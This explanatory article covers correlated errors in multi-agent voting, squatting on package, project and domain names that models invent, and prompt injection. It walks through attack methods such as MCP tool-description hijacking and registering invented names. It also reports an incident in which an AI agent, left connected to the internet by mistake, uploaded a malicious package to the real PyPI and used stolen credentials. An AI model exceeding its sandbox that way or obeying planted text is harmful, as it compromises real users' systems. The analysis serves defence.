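The theorem requires that the algorithm be only a little better than the firms' own rankings and that the firms compete for the same candidates. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, both firms gain from using it. Two companies whose agents write invoice software take nothing from each other, so the theorem does not apply to them. It might apply to agents that recruit staff or bid for the same flats.

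Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call the loss in the 2021 model modest and dependent on particular conditions. They cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for a similar market and also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

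Hedden and Raghavan point out that arguments for diversity usually assume independent errors, which is implausible for both people and algorithms. In their simulations, firms did best when they all used one ranking that averaged many independent estimates. They did slightly worse with separate rankings, and worst when they all shared one ordinary ranking. So a shared system can work well if it combines enough independent information, though collecting that information may be expensive.

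People who all rely on the same algorithm may never discover its mistakes. If every recruiter follows one ranking, nobody hires the person it underrates, so nobody learns that the ranking was wrong.

These results concern the average quality of hires in ordinary conditions, so they don't establish a maximum for the losses when an unusual input or an attacker triggers the same failure everywhere.

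### When voting helps

Companies can try to catch errors by giving several agents the same job and accepting the majority answer. Suppose three agents each answer yes or no and are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, which is the chance that exactly two err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) plus the chance that all three do (0.1³).

Now suppose half of each checker's errors have a shared cause. In 5 per cent of cases, all three are wrong together. In the other 95 per cent, each errs independently with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, and at least two err 0.8 per cent of the time. The majority is then wrong in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.76 per cent, of all cases. Adding more checkers hardly helps:

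| Number of checkers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.76% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.13% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.00% |

The second column falls towards zero, but the third can never fall below the 5 per cent that comes from the shared cause. The first few checkers help, but after that the company should look for one that errs for different reasons. A test suite might be more useful than a sixth copy of the model.

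A shared cause has the opposite effect on a chain of agents that must all succeed. If four stages each succeed 75 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 32 per cent of the time when failures are independent and 75 per cent when they always coincide. The chain never succeeds if no two failures coincide, because the four failure rates add up to 100 per cent. A company that knows only the individual rates therefore knows only that the chain succeeds between 0 and 75 per cent of the time.

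Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible success rates by measuring how often stages succeed or fail together. On data from a four-stage system, adding more of these joint measurements raised the success rate they could guarantee from 25 to 41 per cent, without assuming that the stages fail independently.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when errors are nearly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to produce the whole solution themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always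 failed with more.

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, for every answer. Each call received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so old mistakes could not build up in the context. For each move, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

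1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ].

If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move per million and gives about a 34 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

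Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong about a particular move. If the wrong answer comes up 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer only 23 per cent of the time. Requiring a larger lead reduces that percentage further.

Errors were not fully independent even in this puzzle. In the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, although the model had got no move wrong both times when Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on a sample of 10,000 moves. The system reduced these double errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because such answers were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

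Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In two sample wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and made the same illegal move. But the answers described the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different candidates, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

Most work lacks several features that made this possible. The researchers supplied a correct strategy and divided the task into small, similar steps. Each step had one right answer, so a program could check whether answers matched exactly. A few lines described everything the agent needed to know, and nothing irreversible happened before the vote ended.

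A developer who asks for an invoice export does not supply such a list of steps. Two correct versions of the code may look completely different, so counting matching answers would require a way to recognise code that does the same thing. The right choice at one step may depend on an instruction from much earlier. If the request is misleading about dates, most of the votes may be wrong in the same way.

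Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle tests only execution, and that it is not yet known which tasks are hard to break up this way. In a first attempt to go further, they had agents divide up multiplication problems themselves and vote on each part. The system solved all the five-digit problems in the test.

### Voting in office work

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. The system splits a task into small actions and runs each one five times across several models. It groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60 per cent of the votes. Otherwise it collects more answers, up to a total of 13. A model then picks the best answer from the winning group. Patel and colleagues say the system meets the Six Sigma manufacturing standard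 of at most 3.4 defects per million, even though each model errs 5 per cent of the time.

The paper calculates this rate with a formula that assumes errors are independent, not by counting mistakes in actual work. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1 per million, and 3.4 per million is only the target. But the paper's own measurements contradict the assumption of independence. It reports an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 when the model's answers were made more random, and about 0.08 between different model families.

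Patel and colleagues' theorem for correlated errors bounds the system's error rate at (1 − *r*) times the independent rate plus *r* times the error rate of a single agent, where *r* is the correlation between agents' errors. With *r* at 0.08 and a single-agent error rate of 0.05, the second term alone is 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the target. The paper says the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but its formula for this limit appears to be the wrong way round. For 13 agents, the theorem guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

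The extra votes may not help much with shared errors either. Under the 60 per cent rule, the vote ends if three of the first five answers match, even if they are wrong. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share. The evidence does not support a rate of 3.4 errors per million, though their design may still be much better than a single cheap model.

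Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, counted the errors of a voting system in a very small test. The agents read European Chemicals Agency pages and listed the official hazard codes for a substance. Three different models read the pages for nine substances ten times each, and the system kept every code that a majority reported. Over the whole test, GPT-5-mini made no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 times and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 times.

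The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. It missed one because a call to Gemini failed for technical reasons, leaving only two models, one of which missed a code. The vote did far better than the weakest model, but a company using only GPT-5-mini would have had no errors. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend comparing a voting system with the best single agent instead of the average one. They tested only nine substances, too few to establish whether the vote or the best model was more reliable.

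They also account for failures in the software that combines the answers. If it fails with probability *v* and the agents' majority is wrong with probability *m*, the system fails with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*m*, which is never less than *v*, however many agents vote. In their model, if the combining software failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

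Replicas also cannot correct an error that they all receive from an earlier stage. In the chemical system, one agent finds the page for a substance and another captures it as images before the three readers begin. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong substance, all three readers may copy the codes on it perfectly and agree on the wrong answer. This follows from the system's design, but the experiment did not measure how often it happens because every reader worked from saved copies of the correct pages.

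The same problem affects the Six Sigma Agent, which passes the winning answer from one action to the next as a verified fact. If the first vote picks the wrong invoice date, all 13 agents in the next vote will start from that date. They might notice the mistake if they could see the original sales record. Adding more votes based on the same wrong date would only make the result look more certain.

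## How attackers register names that models invent

In the PDF example, an attacker could get code onto a developer's machine by registering a package name that models invent. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a form of name squatting, in which someone registers a name in advance so that anyone who requests it receives the registrant's content.

### Why repeated mistakes are worth more to an attacker

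Suppose developers make a million requests for code, and 5 per cent of the answers tell them to install an invented package. If all 50,000 invented names are different, an attacker who registers one of them can expect at most one installation. If a tenth of those answers contain the same name, registering it could bring up to 5,000 installations. The number of answers that recommend a given invented name is *N* × *h* × *q*, where *N* is the number of requests, *h* is the share of answers with an invented name, and *q* is the share of those answers that contain the given name. Published error rates usually correspond to *h*, but an attacker looks for the names with the highest *q*.

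Invented package names that a model repeats are common-cause errors, so an attacker can find them by testing one copy of the model and expect other copies to invent them too. Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on human error. The attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype it. Developers can avoid mistyping a name by copying it from a model's answer or a web page. But if the model invented the name, a developer who copies it exactly still installs the wrong package, and an agent may install it before anyone has seen the name.

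### How often models invent package names

In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names, and later researchers use their measurement as a baseline. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of code in Python and JavaScript, whose main registries are PyPI and npm. Some prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from package descriptions. They collected package names from the installation commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question. They counted any name missing from the registry's full list as invented.

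About 5 per cent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with about 21 per cent for open models. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

Spracklen and colleagues also repeated prompts ten times to see whether the same invented names came back. About 45 per cent came back every time, about 15 per cent came back only sometimes, and about 40 per cent never did. Most invented names are either a stable response to a prompt or an accident that doesn't recur, and an attacker can easily tell the two apart. Developers word the same request in different ways, so any one name probably recurs less often in practice.

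Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist:

| Model | Invented share of packages mentioned | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
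| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last on one measure and first on the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the prompts. The best rate has barely changed since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.59 per cent. But DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, now does as well as the commercial models.

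Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, of 4.6 to 6.1 per cent, which are still in circulation. Those rates were higher partly because Churilov checked names against old lists that lacked recently registered packages. The earlier versions also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name for installation and another inside a program. For example, programs import opencv-python as cv2. For the November 2026 version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries, using two methods on two days, and counted a name as invented only if it did not exist when the model produced it.

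Of the 2,282 different names invented in the test, 104 (less than 5 per cent) came from all five models. These shared names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times that a model mentioned an invented package, or 42 per cent. An attacker who registers one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from the same tutorials, some of which refer to packages informally, or that they extend real naming conventions too far. If so, better training at one company would not stop the others' models from inventing the same names.

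The whole sweep cost about $1,160 in model fees, or about 51 cents per invented name. Registering a package is free.

Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the 45 per cent repeat rate applies only to the 2024 models. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the newer models' training data, which would make their error rates look too low. The models worked without tools, and an agent that looks packages up may make fewer mistakes.

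### How many invented names people register

In November 2026, Churilov checked how many of the 2,282 invented names somebody had registered since the models produced them. He found 25, or about 1 per cent in roughly six months. The share must be somewhat higher among names that are open to registration, because the registries block some of the 2,282. Of the 25 registered names, one had carried malware before npm removed it. Two were empty, including one whose publisher described it as a reservation. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the number of attacks could be from one to more than twenty.

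An accidental release made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts registrations. Churilov had reported the shared names privately to PyPI's security team and the security firm Socket, but a day later the list went into a public archive, where it stayed for six months. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 per cent of each group. Churilov also compared the published names more closely with names that four of the five models had invented, matching them by frequency and length. In that comparison, people had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones.

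The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations to 2.5 points more. This is good evidence that publication did not cause a rush of registrations. But the groups were so small that the test could reliably detect a rise from 1 per cent only if it reached at least about 10.5 per cent. Churilov also knows of only 20 downloads of the archive and one public copy of the list, so perhaps few attackers saw it.

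Attackers have so far registered very few of the names that models invent. It's unclear whether this is because they have easier methods, expect few installations from any one name, or haven't got round to it.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware that the registries later removed. All of this malware predates the test, and whoever uploaded it may have chosen the names for reasons other than models inventing them, such as their similarity to popular packages. The models still recommend these names after the removal. npm has put its own placeholder under each of its 13 names, so an agent that requests one now gets nothing harmful.

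### Wrong owners and wrong skills

Agents fetch many things by name besides packages. A GitHub project's address includes its owner's name, but people often remember only the project's name. If a developer asks an agent to download a project by that name alone, the agent has to work out who owns it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use the term HalluSquatting for attacks that exploit such wrong guesses.

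Researchers asked six models, without web search, for the addresses of 15 projects, 100 times each. For five famous projects from 2018 or earlier, fewer than 1 per cent of answers gave the wrong owner. For ten popular projects from 2025, 92 per cent did, probably because most of those projects appeared after the models' training data ended. An attacker could use a wrong answer only if it named an account that nobody had registered, which happened in 27 per cent of the answers about the recent projects. Most of the other wrong answers gave an existing account or an obvious placeholder.

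In 1,381 runs, Cursor's command-line agent chose the right project 93 per cent of the time when it searched the web first and 1 per cent of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. The agent decided whether to search, so this was not a controlled comparison, but few explanations other than the search itself could account for such a large gap. In the same agent, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 runs on the recent projects, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched less than a third of the time, was wrong in about 70 per cent of its runs.

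Spira and colleagues found similar mistakes with skills, which are add-ons of instructions and code for personal assistants such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw users install them from a marketplace called ClawHub. When the researchers requested 14 different skills, OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for an unregistered name in 127 of 140 trials (91 per cent). It had usually shortened the skill's name or used its displayed title instead of its official identifier. The researchers had chosen skills whose names made these mistakes likely, so the rate for skills in general is probably much lower.

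They then tested whole attacks. They registered wrong names, put harmless copies of the originals there, and counted how often each product fetched the copy. They added harmful files only on their own machines, to see whether the agent would run a planted program:

| Product | Trials | Trials in which it fetched the copy | Estimated success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 20 | 7 | 25% |
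| Cursor CLI | 20 | 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| Windsurf | 20 | 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cline | 20 | 11 | 45% |
| OpenClaw (three models) | 10 per model | 8 to 10 | 40 to 100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 | 10 | 100% |

These samples are too small to rank the products. With 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 47 per cent for Cursor's 25 per cent, and about 43 to 82 per cent for Windsurf's 65 per cent. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 70 per cent. The products also used different models, and all six coding assistants were tested on the same project, so the results might differ for another one. Some assistants read the planted files only after the user asked a further question, such as how to run the project. Whether they then follow instructions in those files is a question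 of prompt injection.

The experiments show that when a widely used product fetches the wrong resource, it can end up running an attacker's program. The researchers never uploaded malicious files, so they did not test whether such files would pass the malware checks on GitHub and ClawHub.

### Invented web addresses

Models also invent web addresses. In June 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting*, a study of the addresses that models produced for 913 well-known brands. The researchers sent 685,339 prompts to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million addresses, about 37 per cent of which led nowhere. They designed the prompts to elicit invented addresses, so ordinary users would probably see a lower share.

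Unit 42 estimates that about 250,000 of the invented domains are open to registration, but the true number may be much smaller. It also reports that only 10.8 per cent of the dead addresses, or about 87,600, involved an unregistered domain, which is too few to include 250,000 different domains. The other dead addresses were wrong pages or subdomains on existing sites.

The researchers then watched for new registrations and report that criminals registered some of the domains 18 to 51 days after a model first produced them. One imitated a national postal service's online marketplace and hosted a kit for stealing payment details. Tracking the domains that models produce can give early warning of fraud, but these registrations are weak evidence that criminals get names from models. A brand name followed by a word like "login" is an obvious choice for a human fraudster too, and someone had registered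 one of the domains 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Some names in a list of many thousands of plausible domains will also match new registrations by chance. To measure how much the models contribute, researchers would need to compare the registration rate of these domains with that of similar domains that models do not produce.

### When the instructions are out of date

An agent can request an unregistered name even when its model didn't invent it. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt on their websites to give AI agents information, including installation commands. In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up examined 8,265 of these files from 6,214 web domains of defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies (the largest American firms by revenue). On 120 sites, a file referred to a package or domain that nobody had registered.

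The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that only reported back when a machine ran them. According to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), the first response came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed from other Fortune 500 companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

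TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the names were unregistered because companies had renamed or abandoned packages, made copying errors, or published documentation that a model had partly invented. So a model that never invents a name could still install an attacker's package by following a company's own instructions. The responses show that agents at real companies install packages this way, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many agents read those files.

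In one case, an agent carried out the attack itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into the systems of a fictional company. Claude found the company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist. According to its prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI, believing that the registry was part of the exercise.

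The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. Claude's code took the company's credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get into more of the company's systems.

No real company was following the fictional instructions, so the 15 installations must have had other causes. Scanners that install every new package may account for many of them. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people or agents an invented name has misled. The llms.txt study is better evidence because it recorded which programs started the installations.

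### Checking names before installation

The simplest remedy, looking up each package in the registry before the agent installs it, does almost nothing against squatting on its own. An unregistered name would fail to install anyway, and a name that an attacker has registered passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues warn that any list that merely copies the registry has the same weakness. Looking names up is still worthwhile when an agent writes code or documentation that others will use later, because it keeps unregistered names out of files where an attacker might find them.

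In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a second check for packages that exist but look suspicious. A classifier examines the package's name and registry information, such as the number of maintainers. If either check fails, the system prompts the model again, then a larger one. They tested this with two Llama models from the same family on 300 Python requests, about a third of which were designed to provoke invented package names.

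The system flagged 179 package names. About half already existed on PyPI, so checking only whether a name exists would have missed them. Raj and Sahu did not establish that these packages were malicious, and some may be genuine packages with little information attached. Two features, the number of maintainers and a link to a GitHub page, provide 82 per cent of the classifier's signal. Attackers can also create a convincing project page, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, so such a classifier is likely to work better against careless attackers than well-prepared ones.

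Asking the same model again fixed about a quarter of the failed first answers. The larger model fixed only 14 of the remaining 85, probably in part because the two models share many errors. In the end, 76 per cent of the requests produced code with no flagged package. For the rest, the system can only warn the user not to install the package.

A company can instead restrict agents to an approved list of packages that somebody has examined. This protects against newly registered names because being on the public registry isn't enough to get a package onto the list. But the list's quality depends on how well the packages are examined, and developers have to wait when they need a new one. Setting a minimum age for packages takes less work. Refusing any package less than a day old would have blocked the one that Claude uploaded, but it would not stop an attacker who registers a name and waits.

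For projects and skills, Spira and colleagues recommend changing the software so that an agent must search before it fetches anything. Their results suggest that this would prevent most wrong guesses, but not all. For one project whose name resembled others, an agent running Gemini searched every time and still chose wrongly in up to 55 per cent of runs. A search also cannot help if the documentation it finds is out of date.

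### What registries can do

Registries already block some of the names that models invent. When Churilov reported more than a hundred shared PyPI names from the earlier, longer list, PyPI's security team found that its rules left only 41 open to registration. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Four of the other six were in an npm namespace owned by an existing organisation, where nobody else can publish. Churilov has not repeated this review for the corrected list.

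A registry could also reserve the names that models are most likely to invent. Reserving all 205,474 names in the 2024 study would be impractical, but the errors of the newer models are concentrated enough that a short list would cover many of them. Reserving the 104 shared names would cover 42 per cent of the invented mentions in Churilov's test. The registry would have to update the list as models change, and attackers could still use the less common names.

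Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub could stop different owners from using the same project name. That would prevent their attack on projects, but it would also disrupt ordinary work, since developers routinely keep their own copies of a project under its original name.

It is also unclear who is responsible for fixing the problem. When the team reported its findings, GitHub replied that letting people create projects under available names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from the models and agents. Anthropic replied that its security programme excludes hallucinations and that the agents in question were other companies' products. Google filed a bug report with its product team. ClawHub accepted that wrong names are a risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest ones, but pointed out that an attacker would also have to get past its malware checks.

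### Preventing the model from writing an invented name

Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. A language model scores every possible next token and then picks one, usually one with a high score. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that detects the start of an installation command and from then on rules out every token that cannot lead to a name on a given list. If the list contained only the packages reportlab and requests, then after the letters "re" the model could continue only towards one of those two names, and it could end the name only when it was complete.

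The researchers tested PackMonitor with a list of 706,618 PyPI packages on five models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had previously invented 3.3 to 8.4 per cent of the packages they recommended, and PackMonitor reduced this to zero for all five. Answers took 7 to 28 per cent longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds.

Other methods reduced the rate by less or had worse side effects. DeepSeek-Coder's rate fell from 8.4 per cent to 5.8 per cent when the prompt included the names of relevant packages, and to 7.6 per cent when the model checked its own answers. Further training on examples without invented names worked better. In a separate experiment, it cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the model's score on a standard programming test dropped from 72.6 to 45.7 per cent. PackMonitor, which acts only on installation commands, left that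 score unchanged.

The zero means only that every recommended package was on the list. When the software blocks an invented name, the model has to write another, which may be the wrong package for the job or an attacker's imitation of the right one. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. They also tested only one kind of installation command in chat answers, so they do not know how well the method works for complete agents or for files that list a program's packages. The software needs the model's token scores, so a company that uses a closed model over the internet would generally depend on the model's provider to install it.

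The protection also depends on how current the list is. If the operator updates it from PyPI every day, it will include packages that attackers registered the day before. If the operator keeps an old copy, the model cannot recommend malicious packages registered since, or new genuine ones. PackMonitor accepts custom lists, so a company could use its own list of approved packages. An attacker would then have to get a package past the company's reviewers before the model could recommend it.

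## Prompt injection

A list of approved packages keeps most attackers' packages away from an agent, but it cannot stop a planted sentence like the one in the PDF example, which told agents to send passwords to an outside address. That attack works if the model obeys the sentence as if the developer had written it.

### One sequence of tokens

A harness uses special tokens to mark the role of each message, such as developer or tool, but the model receives all the messages as one continuous sequence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate a user's request from a fetched web page, and that the model processes both through the same mechanism. If a model ignores a command on a web page, it does so because it learned to in training.

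Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) tested how far models rely on the markers. They put identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles and trained a classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

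On average, the classifier put the probability that the model's own reasoning was reasoning at 85 per cent with the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. This model therefore seems to recognise a role mainly by the style of the text, which an attacker can choose even without being able to change the markers.

In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70 per cent when it measured the most. Other differences between the attacks might explain part of that correlation. A separate experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. Ye and colleagues reworded planted text that imitated a trusted role, keeping its argument but removing the imitated style, and its success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

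Some researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is ordinarily the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the embeddings of data in a fixed way, so the two differ from the first layer. This improved the separation even without special safety training, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the later layers still have to learn how to use the difference.

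### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by taking the name a visitor types and pasting it into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it, and can then read or change other people's records.

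Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it cannot run anything in the name.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous because language models do not separate commands from data as databases do. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. A developer can put a web page between quotation marks or label it as data, but the label is more text for the model to take into account.

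For that reason, David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. The article proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix such a program, but with a model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage. David C suggests that a language model may not suit the job if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

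The history of SQL injection is a useful warning. Attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safer defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software with similarly little protection.

Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, also called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. The NCSC argument rules out guaranteed protection, but not a very low success rate for attacks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on a case in which some 6,000 attempts had failed, thinks that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against using a model where an injection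 could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the instructions of the company running the agent. For example, a customer might get a shop's assistant to grant a discount the shop forbids. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer prohibits.

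In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the agent will read instead of sending them to the agent directly. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of attack and, according to *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), demonstrated it on deployed systems, with data theft among the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls it agent hijacking.

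Indirect injection is usually the more serious problem for agents because the user is the victim, and the agent acts with the user's access. It may also be harder to prevent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and an average of 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

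Attackers can plant text almost anywhere that an agent reads:

- **Web pages**, including customer reviews, advertisements and sidebars.
- **E-mail**, which anyone can send to an agent that manages an inbox.
- **Documents**, such as CVs, invoices and reports.
- **Code**, including comments, configuration files, file names and the descriptions of proposed changes.
- **Output from programs**, such as error messages and logs.
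- **Tool descriptions**, which tell the model what each tool does and how to call it.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because users rarely see them. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool's provider writes its description. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration in which the security firm Invariant Labs built a tool that supplied trivia. The firm later changed the tool's description to affect how the agent used a separate, genuine WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to an outsider. Asking the user for approval didn't help, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

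### When the agent should follow an instruction it reads

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction, so whether a sentence counts depends on who wrote it and why, which is often unclear from the wording.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get an open-source project running. The project's README, which explains how to use it, tells readers to install a certain package. The agent should install it, as the developer would have. But if an attacker has changed the package name in the README, the agent should not install the package, even though the instruction looks just as ordinary. The agent can tell the difference only with information from elsewhere, such as who edited the file or what the package contains.

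An attacker may be able to exploit an agent by planting false data rather than instructions. Suppose an agent that pays invoices looks up a supplier's bank details on a web page where an attacker has posted a false account number. The agent then pays the attacker. This is not strictly prompt injection, because the agent followed only its user's instructions. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent it, because the agent would still use the false number as data.

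Ye and colleagues observe that a manager's request to transfer money is routine, while the same request from a stranger could be catastrophic. If the requests arrive by e-mail, both reach the model as tool output, and both are untrusted content because neither the user nor the operator wrote them. If the user has told the agent to carry out the manager's requests, it should make the transfer. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, it should report the request and leave the decision to the user. The agent also needs some way to check that the manager sent the message.

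An agent that literally applied a rule to ignore every instruction in data could not follow a README, try the fix that an error message recommends or work through colleagues' bug reports. A narrower rule would let outside text affect how the agent does the user's task but not give it new tasks. This would stop the sentence about sending passwords to an outside address but not the altered README, because installing packages is part of the job.

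Nguyen and colleagues found that telling a model not to follow planted instructions can either raise or lower the share of users' tasks it completes under attack, depending on the model. With this warning, the completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, probably because the planted text distracted them less. For Gemma 3 12B, it fell by 16.9 points.

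### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming competition of March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 by attacking agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to make it disclose another patient's records. Participants could type to an agent or plant text in data it read. They saw the results immediately, so they could revise an attack and try again.

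Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, a success rate of about 3.4 per cent. Every model failed repeatedly, at rates that Gray Swan put between 1.47 and 6.49 per cent.

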